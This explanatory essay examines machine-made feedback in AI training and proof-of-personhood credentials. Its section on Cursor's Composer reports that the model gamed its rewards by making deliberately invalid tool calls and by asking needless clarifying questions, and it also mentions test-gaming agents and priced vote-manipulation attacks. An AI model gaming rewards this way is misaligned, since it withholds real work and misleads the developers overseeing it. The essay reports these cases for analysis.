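The best recent figure for machine-written text comes from another Pew study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. In 2021, before ChatGPT, the same detector flagged about 1% of pages on .com sites, so false alarms probably account for only a small part of the current figure.

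The share of web pages written by machines matters for models that train on web text, but it doesn't show what share of ratings is machine-made. A machine-written page may get no ratings at all, or sincere ones from people. The two shares can differ widely. On Community Notes, for example, AI systems write a large part of the notes, but the rules let only people rate them.

Automated traffic is an even poorer guide to how much feedback is machine-made. It consists of requests to web servers, and a search engine's crawler can make millions of them without expressing an opinion. Even when machines do leave feedback, the number of requests doesn't show how much they leave, since an agent may open forty pages before leaving one review, and a script may need few requests to vote from a hundred accounts.

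### Ratings, votes and training data

Public measurements are scarcest for the ratings and comparisons that developers use in training, the feedback that matters most here. An outside researcher can hire 200 people on Prolific and record their keystrokes, but ChatGPT's ratings go to OpenAI, and outsiders cannot see which accounts gave them, how quickly, or from what software. A rating also contains less evidence of its source than a written answer does. The 2023 classifier had about a hundred words to examine in each summary, but a thumbs-up looks the same whether a person or a program gives it.

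A survey of 100 experienced researchers by Velutharambath and colleagues comes closest to covering the data that developers buy. Of those researchers, 38 had collected crowdworkers' writing to train models and 58 had collected it to evaluate models' output. Among the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, six kept them in the data without marking or separating them. Some unmarked machine text therefore probably reaches training sets, but the survey doesn't measure how much.

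A developer also can't apply the 30% figure for summarising to comparisons. Clicking on the better of two answers takes no writing, so a chatbot saves less work. If the answers are long or technical, though, reading them is most of the job, and a rater can avoid it by pasting both into a chatbot and choosing the one it recommends.

Unlike paid raters, ordinary users earn nothing for a thumbs-up, which removes the main reason for survey fraud. The remaining sources of machine-made feedback are people who want to promote or damage a product, and agents that give feedback while doing other tasks. A survey also usually takes one response from each account, while a product may record every rating. If machines run 1% of accounts and each of those accounts gives 50 times as many ratings as a person does, machines supply about 34% of the ratings.

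The machine-made share of responses can rise very quickly when anyone can respond. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot care survey launched in September 2025. The researchers planned to promote it on social media and through professional networks, and they expected about 60 responses. They received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. Digg had a similar experience within hours of its public launch. A rating button open to anyone is more like these cases than like Prolific, which knows its participants and can exclude them.

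None of these studies documents a deployed model that became worse because of machine-made feedback. They examine the answers but do not test how those answers affect a model trained on them. OpenAI's account of the update that made GPT-4o flattering mentions no machine raters, so that update is not an example either. To show that machine-made feedback had made a model worse, a developer would have to identify the machine-made ratings in its own records, retrain the model without them, and compare the two versions.

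## Is feedback from real people better than feedback from machines?

Outsiders cannot see the records needed to tell whether machine-made feedback has damaged a model, and there may be little damage to find. If a model gives 391 as the answer to 17 × 23, the verdict "correct" is equally useful for training whether it comes from a mathematician, a crowdworker or a script. On this view, developers should care whether feedback is accurate, and its origin matters only as evidence of accuracy.

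### When machine ratings beat human ones

The argument is strongest when human ratings are scarce. Suppose a developer averages n independent ratings of an answer. If the source of the ratings is off by B on average, and single ratings vary around that average with variance σ², the expected squared error is

$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With σ² = 1, the mean rating from 100 people who are right on average has an expected squared error of 0.01. A machine that is always off by exactly 0.05 in the same direction has a squared error of 0.0025. The developer would need more than 400 people to do better than the machine.

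This example assumes that people are right on average. They may be wrong on questions of fact, as Kongsilp's simulated customers were when they thanked an agent for failures they could not see. Human ratings are then biased too, and if their bias is larger than the machine's, collecting more of them will not make up for it. On questions about what people like, the average person is right by definition, so only the machine can be biased. Much of the disagreement about human and machine feedback arises because developers are asking different kinds of questions.

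### Tests and proofs

Developers can check some answers without a rater. To train a model to program, a developer can have it write several programs for the same task, run each against a set of tests, and give a reward of 1 to those that pass and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. In mathematics, the developer can compare the model's result with a known solution, or have the model write its proof in a formal language that software checks step by step.

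People still choose the tests and state the theorem. A program that passes 20 tests may fail on an input that none of them covers. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but not that the theorem expresses what somebody wanted to know. A faulty test can also reward cheating, as it did with Vaid's agents. Jackson and colleagues mention a model that splits code into artificially small functions to score well on a measure of complexity.

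### How good does a checker have to be?

A checker can be useful even if it makes mistakes. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed a model that attaches one of two labels to each example and is wrong with probability p. A checker keeps a correct label with probability k_r and a wrong one with probability k_w, and a new model trains on whatever the checker keeps. With unlimited data, the new model learns the right rule if

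$$p < \frac{1}{1 + k_w/k_r}$$

Rearranging the condition gives p × k_w < (1 − p) × k_r, which means that fewer wrong labels than correct ones must pass the check.

| Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Highest error rate the checker can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no checking) | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 9% | 3% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | Anything below 100% |

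Only the ratio of k_w to k_r matters. A checker that throws away 91% of the correct labels can therefore be as good as one that keeps far more of them, if the developer generates ten times as many examples. The theorem also predicts a sudden switch from learning the right rule just inside the limit to learning the exact opposite just outside it. The proof covers only simple linear models with unlimited data, but the researchers' simulations showed the switch too. In further simulations with a weak checker, about 10,000 examples gave better results than a larger number.

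Feng and colleagues then tried a task with many possible answers. They trained a small neural network on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are numbers that ordinary software can calculate. The network came within 1% of the right answer for 20.2% of new matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right in 60.4% of cases. The candidate to which it gave the highest probability was right in only 19.2%, so its probabilities were a poor guide to which candidate was right.

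New networks trained on the original network's unchecked answers did worse than the original, even with 10 million answers. Filtering the answers with a perfect checker nearly doubled accuracy. The new networks began to beat the original when the checker let through fewer than roughly 54% of the wrong answers. I calculate from these figures that about two thirds of the remaining answers were still wrong at that point, so the networks could improve even when most of their training answers were wrong. This is probably because numerical answers can be wrong in many different ways, whereas with only two labels, all wrong answers to a question are identical.

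Feng and colleagues also had Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, summarise news articles, and tested ways of selecting summaries for training. The best method was to keep those most similar to a professional's summary of the same article. A model trained on the top eighth by this measure did better than one trained on all the professional summaries. Llama 3 writes better summaries than Llama 2, but using it to select Llama 2's summaries was little better than selecting at random, and using Llama 2 itself worked better. A stronger model is therefore not always a better checker, because a checker has to distinguish good answers from bad ones written by the model it is checking.

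The summary experiment is weaker evidence than the eigenvalue experiment that human work is unnecessary. Its best checker needed a professionally written summary of every article. The final test also measured word overlap with professional summaries, which favours a model whose training examples were chosen for that overlap.

### Which examples to keep

Even among correct examples, some are more useful than others. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) represents the truth, the labelling model and the checker as three directions in space. The labelling model's error rate is its angle from the truth divided by 180 degrees, so an angle of 18 degrees means 10% of its labels are wrong. The paper proves that when data is plentiful and the checker is excellent, a developer who keeps a fixed share of the examples should keep the hardest ones if the labelling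 model is excellent and the easiest ones if it is poor.

Their experiments with ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, fit this pattern. Keeping easy examples worked better than keeping hard ones when the labelling model had learned from 160,000 photographs, but the reverse was true when it had learned from all 1.2 million. A model trained on its own labels for several rounds lost accuracy if it used every example, but its accuracy held steady if it used only hard examples with valid labels.

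The theory may also explain why training on fewer, selected problems sometimes improves mathematical reasoning more than training on a larger set. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model trained on 1,000 selected problems solved 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for a model trained on the full pool of 59,000. On the hardest AIME questions, however, increasing the training data from 1,000 examples to a million raised the score from 28.4% to 64.9%. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the original model was already good at typical problems but poor at the hardest ones. They proposed this explanation after the results were known, and their theorems cover only linear classifiers.

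### The model ends up where its checker is

Repeated filtering carries a risk that may not be visible after one round. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a model that retrains on its own output after a checker has removed whatever lies too far from the checker's own estimate. They proved for linear regression that the model improves at first under suitable conditions, but eventually converges to the checker's estimate. The checker's strictness affects how fast the model converges, but not where it ends up.

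For example, suppose the true value is 10, the checker's estimate is 11 and the model starts at 7. The model improves until it reaches 10, and then gets worse until it settles at 11. A developer who stopped measuring after the first few rounds would see only the improvement.

The early gains from filtering can be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. By the end, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 originals. Without filtering, they degenerated. In this theory, the checker can be a person or a better model, and a biased person skews the retrained model just as a biased machine does.

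### Written principles

Where no test exists, a developer can describe a good answer in words and have a model apply the description. Anthropic introduced a well-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. A model criticised its own answers using written principles, rewrote them, and learned from the new versions. A model then used the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replaced human comparisons about harmfulness, though people still made the comparisons about helpfulness. In 2023, the UltraFeedback dataset extended AI feedback to general quality by having GPT-4 score answers from many models.

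Developers now also have models score each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. At Meta, Nie and colleagues use AI judges to monitor whether their social chatbots lecture users or break character. By this measure, the share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second and eighth models. The team still relies on human annotators for its main reward.

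*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) shows how a rubric can fail. The researchers removed one section from good academic papers, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write a replacement, and asked the same two models to judge the sections. Depending on the set-up, the models preferred the machine-written section to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. Models are known to favour text like their own, so training on these judgements could reinforce the habits the researchers wanted to remove.

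The experiment assumes that the expert's section is better than the machine-written one. If some of the machine-written sections were better, the machine judges were right to prefer them. The researchers corrected the judges by adjusting their rubrics until they favoured good human writing in a set of training papers. With the new rubrics, the judges also favoured the human sections in other papers.

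### When people are the standard

For questions of taste, such as whether a poem is appealing, people's judgement is part of what the developer is trying to measure. This isn't true of a question like what the eigenvalues of a matrix are, where the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In Feng and colleagues' condition, p is the share of wrong answers, and nobody can calculate it for questions of taste without first asking people.

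Machines can learn to predict such judgements, with mixed success. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on pairs of texts that differed in subjective appeal. Fourteen language models agreed with the recorded preference 53.9% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Reward models averaged 58.2%, and the best reached 81.8% in English. Models that were better at reasoning were hardly any better at this task. Newer models may do better, but even the best must learn people's tastes from people. Developers also need new human judgements to find out when those tastes have changed.

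A judge may correctly notice that one answer is shorter and another more thorough, and still not know which the reader would prefer. *JudgeProfile* (2026) separates noticing an answer's qualities from deciding how much each one matters, and notes that better perception does not determine whose standards a judge should follow.

Different users want different things. Jin and colleagues used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 ChatGPT users from their conversations. About 50% preferred detailed answers and 36% concise ones, while the rest showed no clear preference. A judge that always favoured detail would be wrong for about two in five of the users who had a preference. Jin and colleagues therefore had a model summarise each user's tastes and gave the summary to a reward model, which scored possible answers for that user. This improved personalisation in their tests, and a human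 study had similar results. Machines do most of the rating, but they rely on a record of what each person said.

### Do real users keep a model on course?

Training directly on people's reactions might seem safe if people are the standard for such questions. Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. The company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, and tests it for serious regressions before each release. Because the cycle is short, the feedback is about the current model or one very close to it.

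Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5, in which different users received different versions. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The first two figures measure the same behaviour the training rewards, so they are weaker evidence that the model became more useful in other ways. The company gives no margin of error.

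Composer also found two ways to cheat. One was to misuse the tools it calls to do things like read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the model has an 80% chance of failing. A real attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

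The other trick was to ask needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Without a correction, the model would have edited less and less. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users, who notice when their work isn't getting done. In this case, though, the company found the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and then changed the reward.

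Nie and colleagues found the opposite problem with clarifying questions. Users of Meta's chatbots rarely gave a thumbs-up to an early question, even a useful one, and waited to rate the final answer. A model that predicted thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over questions. This delay was one of four reasons the team judged such models unsuitable for direct optimisation. Another was that users tended to press thumbs-up during friendly goodbyes.

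The share of positive reactions also varied between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. If users liked 90% of the role-play replies they rated but only 50% of the images, a model could predict their reactions fairly well from the activity alone, without learning what makes a good reply. Finally, the predictions depended too much on the mood of the earlier conversation and too little on the latest reply.

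Real users helped Meta catch the failure of its twelfth model, which the reward model trained on user traffic had scored too highly. In an A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. A reward model trained on internal conversations had also indicated a problem, with a win rate of only 43.7%. Users' behaviour was more useful here as a test of the finished model than as a target for training.

Human feedback can also fail as a test, as it did in the trial of the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and included no specific test for flattery. The company released the update because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

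The users and expert testers were all people, and they disagreed. Feedback after the release was more useful. The company watched early use, including user feedback, for two days, then changed the model's instructions and began to withdraw the update.

### A case where user signals won, on some measures

The Chinese video app Kuaishou offers a more favourable example. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares training its recommendation system with a reward model that combines several goals and training it with viewers' own behaviour. To score behaviour, the team compared how long someone played a video with how long the same person had played others of similar length. The system counted the top quarter of results in each batch as positive and explicit dislikes as negative, and ignored the rest.

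The table shows the change from the previous system in A/B tests on the main app and on a second version, Kuaishou Lite.

| Measure | Main app, reward model | Main app, user signals | Lite, reward model | Lite, user signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.16% | +0.21% |
| Watch time | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.50% | +0.17% |
| Videos viewed | +0.51% | +0.65% | +0.46% | +0.06% |
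| Likes | +6.55% | +2.44% | +7.80% | +4.01% |
| Follows | +7.27% | +2.01% | +12.24% | +4.42% |
| Comments | +15.47% | +0.94% | +11.28% | +3.96% |
| Videos saved | +1.86% | +1.40% | +4.47% | +1.73% |
| Videos forwarded | +12.02% | +0.80% | +15.92% | +7.70% |

User signals did better on three of the eight measures in the main app and one in Lite, all measuring time or views. The team had built the reward from playing time, so it got more of the behaviour it had rewarded. The reward model did better on likes, comments and every other measure of active interest. Both sets of results depend on human behaviour, and the choice between them depends on which behaviour the company values.

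The report predicted that real feedback would avoid reward hacking, but longer watch time is only a proxy for satisfaction. Feedback from real viewers also did not prevent a side effect. In a further test, where the new system handled all requests, likes and comments rose sharply, but views of new videos without an audience fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in Lite.

### People who have learned from the model

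People's own views can also come from the model they are rating. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for a year and come to share its opinion is judging honestly, unlike a rater who pastes in the chatbot's answer, but their judgement adds little independent evidence.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this loop can lock a whole population into false beliefs. In its model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy but unbiased observations. The AI learns from everyone's beliefs and gives the combined result back to them. People treat this result as independent evidence, although it contains their own views, so they count those views twice and become more confident. The AI then learns from these more confident beliefs.

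Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Everyone eventually becomes certain of a false value if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people and both trust weights at 0.1, the product of the three numbers is exactly 1. One unit of the AI's confidence adds 0.1 units to each person's confidence, and a tenth of that returns to the AI from each of the 100 people, for a total of one unit. With slightly more trust, this recycled confidence grows exponentially. New observations add evidence only at a steady rate, so they cannot outweigh it, and early errors become permanent.

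Everyone in this model is real, distinct and honest. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so the condition may be harder to meet in a large population than it looks. Fact-checking and AI abilities that don't depend on human opinion could also weaken the loop.

Researchers simulated a feedback loop with 100 AI agents that repeatedly consulted an AI authority on four contested topics. The authority's views came from the agents. On every topic, the agents converged on a view near one end of the range. No people took part, and the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but does not show that people behave this way.

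Evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 users and ChatGPT models. In messages about morality, politics or religion, the variety of ideas turned downward after each of three model updates. Over the whole period, it fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and do not know what caused the drops. A narrower range of topics does not prove that anyone's beliefs changed.

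### What proof of humanity could prevent

Proof that each rating comes from a different person would keep machine preferences from being counted as human ones and stop one operator from voting many times. It could also keep an agent's automatic retries from being mistaken for a user's complaints. It is most valuable when products open to anyone collect ratings on matters of taste, because no outside test can expose false ratings later.

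Checking users' identities would have changed little at Cursor, Meta, OpenAI or Kuaishou, none of which attributed its failures to fake users. Composer exploited the rules for turning behaviour into rewards. The people who pressed thumbs-up during a friendly goodbye could all have passed an identity check, as could everyone in Qiu and colleagues' model. A verified person can also paste in a chatbot's opinion.

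Proof of humanity could do harm if a developer used it to discard accurate machine feedback. In the example with 100 people and a slightly biased machine, relying on the people alone would quadruple the expected squared error. Knowing which ratings are human would still help, because the developer could use the human ratings to estimate the machine's bias.

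## How can a system verify that feedback comes from a distinct person?

For years, websites kept bots out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as distorted letters that only people could read. Software can now read them too. *Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025) cites research in which most techniques for breaking CAPTCHAs worked more than half the time, and some worked every time. A developer could ask for passports instead, but would then know who gave each piece of feedback.

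*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes digital credentials that let people show online that they are human. An issuer, such as a government or a company, checks once that an applicant is a person and gives them a credential, which they can then use on many websites. The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography.

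Each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and the holder must have a different pseudonym on each website. Nobody should be able to link these pseudonyms through the credential, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

### One vote, step by step

Suppose Ana wants to give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down, and the developer counts only ratings from people with a credential.

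Ana enrols once by showing her passport to an issuer. The issuer checks that the passport is genuine and that nobody has already enrolled with it, then marks its number as used. Ana's phone creates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which the issuer adds to its list of valid keys. The issuer doesn't need to record which key belongs to which passport, but it must also avoid leaving indirect clues. For example, the time at which a key joined the list could reveal that it was Ana's.

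When Ana rates the answer, her phone sends the rating with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This proof shows that the phone holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the list. If the list contains a million keys, the developer learns only that the rating came from one of a million holders.

Ana could still vote many times, so the phone also sends a nullifier, a number computed from her private key and the name of the service:

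$$N = H(\text{private key},\ \text{service})$$

H is a function that always gives the same output for the same inputs but is practically impossible to run backwards. The proof also covers this calculation, so Ana can't make up a number. The developer counts the vote if N isn't already in its records. If Ana has voted before, the developer can reject the new vote or let it replace the old one. Opening another account with a different email address wouldn't give her a second vote, because N would be the same.

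At another service, the name that goes into H is different, so N is different too. Ana might be 4817 to one company and 2093 to another, and neither could tell that the two numbers belong to the same person. Designers of digital cash used a similar method to stop people from spending the same coin twice.

A developer can also include the answer being rated in the calculation, which gives Ana a new pseudonym for each answer. The developer can then detect a second vote on the same answer but can't link her votes on different answers. This is more private, but the developer can no longer see that one person has rated 5,000 answers in a day, or exclude that person. A developer who wants to limit each person's influence over a model therefore needs a pseudonym that stays the same across ratings.

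The protection covers only the credential. Websites can still recognise Ana by her browser, or because she gave them the same email address.

The one-credential limit also applies separately to each issuer. If a developer accepts credentials from three issuers, Ana may be able to vote three times, and an operator who needs 101 votes could get them from 34 people. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer would have too much power. They argue that a few credentials per person do far less harm than an unlimited number.

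### What counts as evidence of a person

Adler and colleagues describe three ways for an issuer to check an applicant: existing identity documents, biometrics, and vouching by people the issuer already trusts. Websites also use passkeys, login keys stored on a device that the owner usually unlocks with a face, fingerprint or PIN. With passkeys, no issuer compares each user with all the others.

| Evidence | Is a person present? | Does each person count once? | Main weakness |
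|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | At enrolment, if the issuer checks the holder | Yes, if each person has only one such document | Many people have no documents |
| Iris or face scan | At enrolment, and at each vote if the system repeats the check | Yes, if the issuer compares each scan with earlier ones | Sensitive data and special equipment |
| Vouching | Acquaintances say the person exists | Only weakly | Someone with separate social circles may get several credentials |
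| Passkey | Probably, each time someone unlocks the device | No | One phone can hold passkeys for many accounts |

None of these methods shows that the judgement is the person's own, or that the person is informed and honest.

Documents and scans show that a person was present when the issuer granted the credential, but that may have been a year before the vote, and a script on that person's phone could cast the vote. With a passkey, somebody probably touched or looked at the device just now, but the same person may have done so for a hundred accounts. A developer could combine the two methods, using a credential to limit each person to one vote and a device check to make it likely that somebody was there to cast it.

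### Reddit checks the accounts it suspects

Reddit is a large discussion site where votes determine which posts people see. In March 2026, it announced that accounts showing signs of automation might have to prove that a human was behind them. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, chief executive Steve Huffman expects the checks to be rare. They currently use passkeys and Apple's Face ID, and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail.

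In Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*, Huffman describes Face ID and Touch ID as the lightest options, because somebody has to touch or look at the device. He has also acknowledged that passkeys don't prove individuality. Someone with 101 accounts and one phone might therefore be able to approve every check in person, unless Reddit noticed the connection another way.

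Reddit is considering stronger checks by outside companies, including face or iris scans and government documents. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that Reddit wants tools that would hide users' real identities from Reddit and their Reddit activity from the companies doing the checks. Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian doubts that users will accept face scans.

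Since March 31, 2026, Reddit has labeled the profiles of permitted automated accounts. It uses "Developer Platform App" for software built with its own tools and "App" for other automated accounts that it has identified or whose owners have registered them. Reddit also removes about 100,000 accounts a day. These measures concern who runs an account. A person may still post text that a chatbot wrote, and Huffman has no plans to stop this.

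Checking only suspicious accounts spares most users from verification, but it misses any bot that behaves normally enough to avoid suspicion. These bots can affect AI systems as well as Reddit's readers, because chatbots quote Reddit posts and Google reportedly pays $60 million a year to license them. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found a vendor selling upvotes for two cents each and calculated that about 40 cents' worth would bring a planted post into the upvote range that chatbots tend to quote.

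### World ID scans everyone first

World, formerly called Worldcoin, uses a device called the Orb to photograph a person's face and irises. If the person has not enrolled before, World issues them a World ID, a credential they can use with other companies' services. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is one of World's co-founders.

In October 2026 World made a version of its identity check for the video-call service Zoom available to Zoom's business customers. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the software compares a new selfie, the video that others on the call can see, and the picture the Orb took, which stays on the user's phone. If all three match, the user gets a badge. A check lasts 24 hours by default, but an employer can extend that to 30 days, so the badge may show only that the right person was there at some time in the past month.

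A developer collecting anonymous ratings wants to know that each rater has not already given a rating, but doesn't need to know who the rater is. This differs from a business call, where people want to know that a particular colleague is speaking.

World launched the Zoom tool along with products for banks. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes these as combining live-person checks, digital credentials and verification of AI agents. World named no bank as a customer at the launch. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Bain Capital and VanEck Funds are adopting the technology, and that the financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees. Bain Capital's crypto arm and another early user, Pantera Capital, have bought World's cryptocurrency, so their adoption is weak evidence of demand from companies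 with no stake in World.

World said in April 2026 that people had used World ID more than 450 million times, but one person can account for many of those uses. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up.

The uses that World listed in April include dating, signing contracts, video calls, concert tickets and AI agents, but not ratings for training AI. Ide and Sharma wrote in 2025 that chatbots and similar products typically verified users only by email address.

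Community Notes comes closer to using a personhood check for training feedback. Its ratings help train AI writers, and Adler and colleagues cite its rule that each contributor must have a unique phone number, partly to keep out fake accounts. They consider phone numbers poor evidence of a distinct person because one person can too easily get several.

### When an agent carries the proof

In March 2026 World also released a trial version of AgentKit, which lets people lend their proof to AI agents. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that an agent can then show a website that a unique person is using it, without revealing who. World later extended AgentKit to individuals who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*.

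When one person authorises several agents, websites can still recognise that the agents belong to the same person, according to an article on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC. If someone sends out 40 agents and each rates an answer, the developer can count the 40 ratings as one. This would solve much of the problem of agents flooding a system with votes, provided the developer ignores agents that can't prove a person authorised them.

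Adler and colleagues see another benefit. If an agent causes harm and its owner does nothing about it, a website can suspend the owner's right to authorise agents there without needing to learn the owner's name.

The proof does not show whose opinion the rating expresses, since Ana may have told her agent only to book a flight and never seen the answer. A developer who wants her own reaction could require her to approve each rating. World and the software company Vercel offer a tool that adds such a step to an automated process and records that a human verified it. Even then, Ana might approve 30 ratings in a row without reading them.

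### What if people rent out their credentials?

The main objection to personhood credentials is that a verified person can sell their vote. Adler and colleagues expect that if websites set no limits, "authentication farms" will appear, where people pass the check and then hand their accounts to bots. Bot operators already do something similar with CAPTCHAs, paying human workers a fraction of a cent to solve each one.

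Verification does not need to make cheating impossible to be useful. Its value depends on how much it raises the price. The cost of an attack is roughly

$$\text{cost} = \text{number of voices needed} \times \text{price of each voice}$$

An attack makes financial sense only if it is worth more than that to the attacker. The two-cent price comes from the vendor Novaknown found. The $5 price for renting a verified person's vote is an assumption, chosen to show the arithmetic.

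| Attack | Voices needed | Cost at $0.02 | Cost at an assumed $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing a Community Note, as in the earlier example | 10 | $0.20 | $50 |
| Lifting a Reddit post into the range chatbots quote | 20 | $0.40 | $100 |
| Reversing a vote of 550 to 450 | 101 | $2.02 | $505 |

A prankster might spend $2 but not $505, while a company promoting a product could easily afford either. Verification therefore helps most when an attack needs feedback from many people or when the attacker has little to gain. It does nothing against an attack that needs only one person, as in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, where a single user's votes changed a model.

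Limiting how often each person can vote matters as much as verifying that each voter is a distinct person. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, an attacker had to go through about 120,000 comparisons to move a model to the top of Chatbot Arena. If the site verified people but let them vote without limit, one credential and a script would be enough. If it allowed each person 50 comparisons a month, an attacker who wanted to finish within a month would need 2,400 people, which would cost $12,000 at the assumed price of $5 each.

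Such a limit also reduces the influence of machines that nobody meant to use for an attack. In the earlier example, machines ran 1% of accounts but supplied about 34% of ratings because each of those accounts gave 50 times as many ratings as a person. If the developer limited every account to the number of ratings an ordinary person gives, the mach ​ines' share would fall to 1%. Without verification, an operator could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

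Credentials also make bans last longer. Suppose an attacker wants to keep 101 voices active and the website bans a tenth of them every day. Replacing the banned voices costs about 20 cents a day at two cents each, or about $50 a day at $5 each. Over 100 days the attacker also needs about 1,000 more people, none of whom can enrol again at that website with the same credential.

### How expensive would a credential be?

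The real price could be well above or below $5. Adler and colleagues argue that credentials would be expensive because each person has so few. A worker who needs ten seconds per CAPTCHA could solve 101 in 17 minutes but could supply only one verified account, so an attacker who wanted 101 accounts would have to find another 100 people. Sellers also risk losing their own access to the website if it bans them.

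That risk may be small, though, for someone who never uses the website. The system's privacy makes it smaller still, because Ana has a different pseudonym at every service and a ban at one doesn't affect her at the others. She could sell her vote on a site she has never visited and keep using her favourite ones. People who need money and don't care about a particular chatbot might rent out their place there very cheaply.

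Repeated checks would raise the price of buying someone else's verified account. If a developer asks for a new selfie before every tenth rating, the seller has to be available each time. Credentials that expire have a similar effect because the buyer needs the seller's help to renew them. Both measures also inconvenience honest users.

Higher prices for rented votes do little to stop verified people from copying a chatbot's opinion, as some paid crowdworkers do, because they use only their own votes. Verification does limit each of them to one copied opinion instead of a thousand. But the copied opinions of 1,000 verified people may still provide only as much information as a handful of independent ones, because similar chatbots make similar mistakes.

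### Does the check collect too much?

Most of the cryptography protects people after they enrol, but regulators have mainly objected to enrolment itself. According to Torpey, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told Worldcoin in May 2024 to end its scans there because it was collecting more face and iris data than it needed. The Next Web (2026) reports that Bavaria's data protection regulator ordered the deletion of iris data in December 2024, and that Spain's regulator formally warned World in February 2026 about breaches of European data law.

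World answers that its system keeps no central database of people and encrypts their identities so that even the company can't read them. Nusca reports that Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, says users don't have to give World their photo and outsiders can audit the code. This addresses fears that data will leak or that the company will track its users, but it doesn't settle whether a particular use justifies requiring an eye scan. That requirement is harder to justify for a thumbs-up button than for a bank transfer.

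Worldcoin gave cryptocurrency to people who accepted a scan, which caused a separate problem with consent. Torpey reports that Kenya's High Court found in May 2025 that the company had used these payments to obtain consent, and ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. In October 2025 the Philippine privacy regulator concluded that the payments made consent invalid, and ordered the company to stop. A developer that paid users to enrol so they could rate its chatbot might face the same objection.

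A document-based credential avoids the eye scan, and the issuer can delete everything except a record that somebody has enrolled with that document. But even a system that works perfectly can make people cautious if they don't trust it. Adler and colleagues worry that users may hold back for fear that someone will link their words to their identity. Proof of personhood could therefore make raters less honest, particularly on political or intimate subjects.

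Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people about such credentials and found scepticism, partly because the technology was new and its risks were unknown. Participants' willingness to use one depended on what data it required, whether a government or a company issued it, and what it was for. They also saw advantages, such as fairer treatment of genuine users on gaming and survey sites. The interviews help identify people's concerns, but the sample is too small to estimate how common those concerns are.

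### Who would be left out?

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues. Refugees may have particular trouble obtaining or keeping a credential. Biometrics could reach the most people, since nearly everyone has irises or fingerprints, but they only work where there is a device to scan them, and scanners may make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Privacy regulators have also objected to biometrics more than to any other method.

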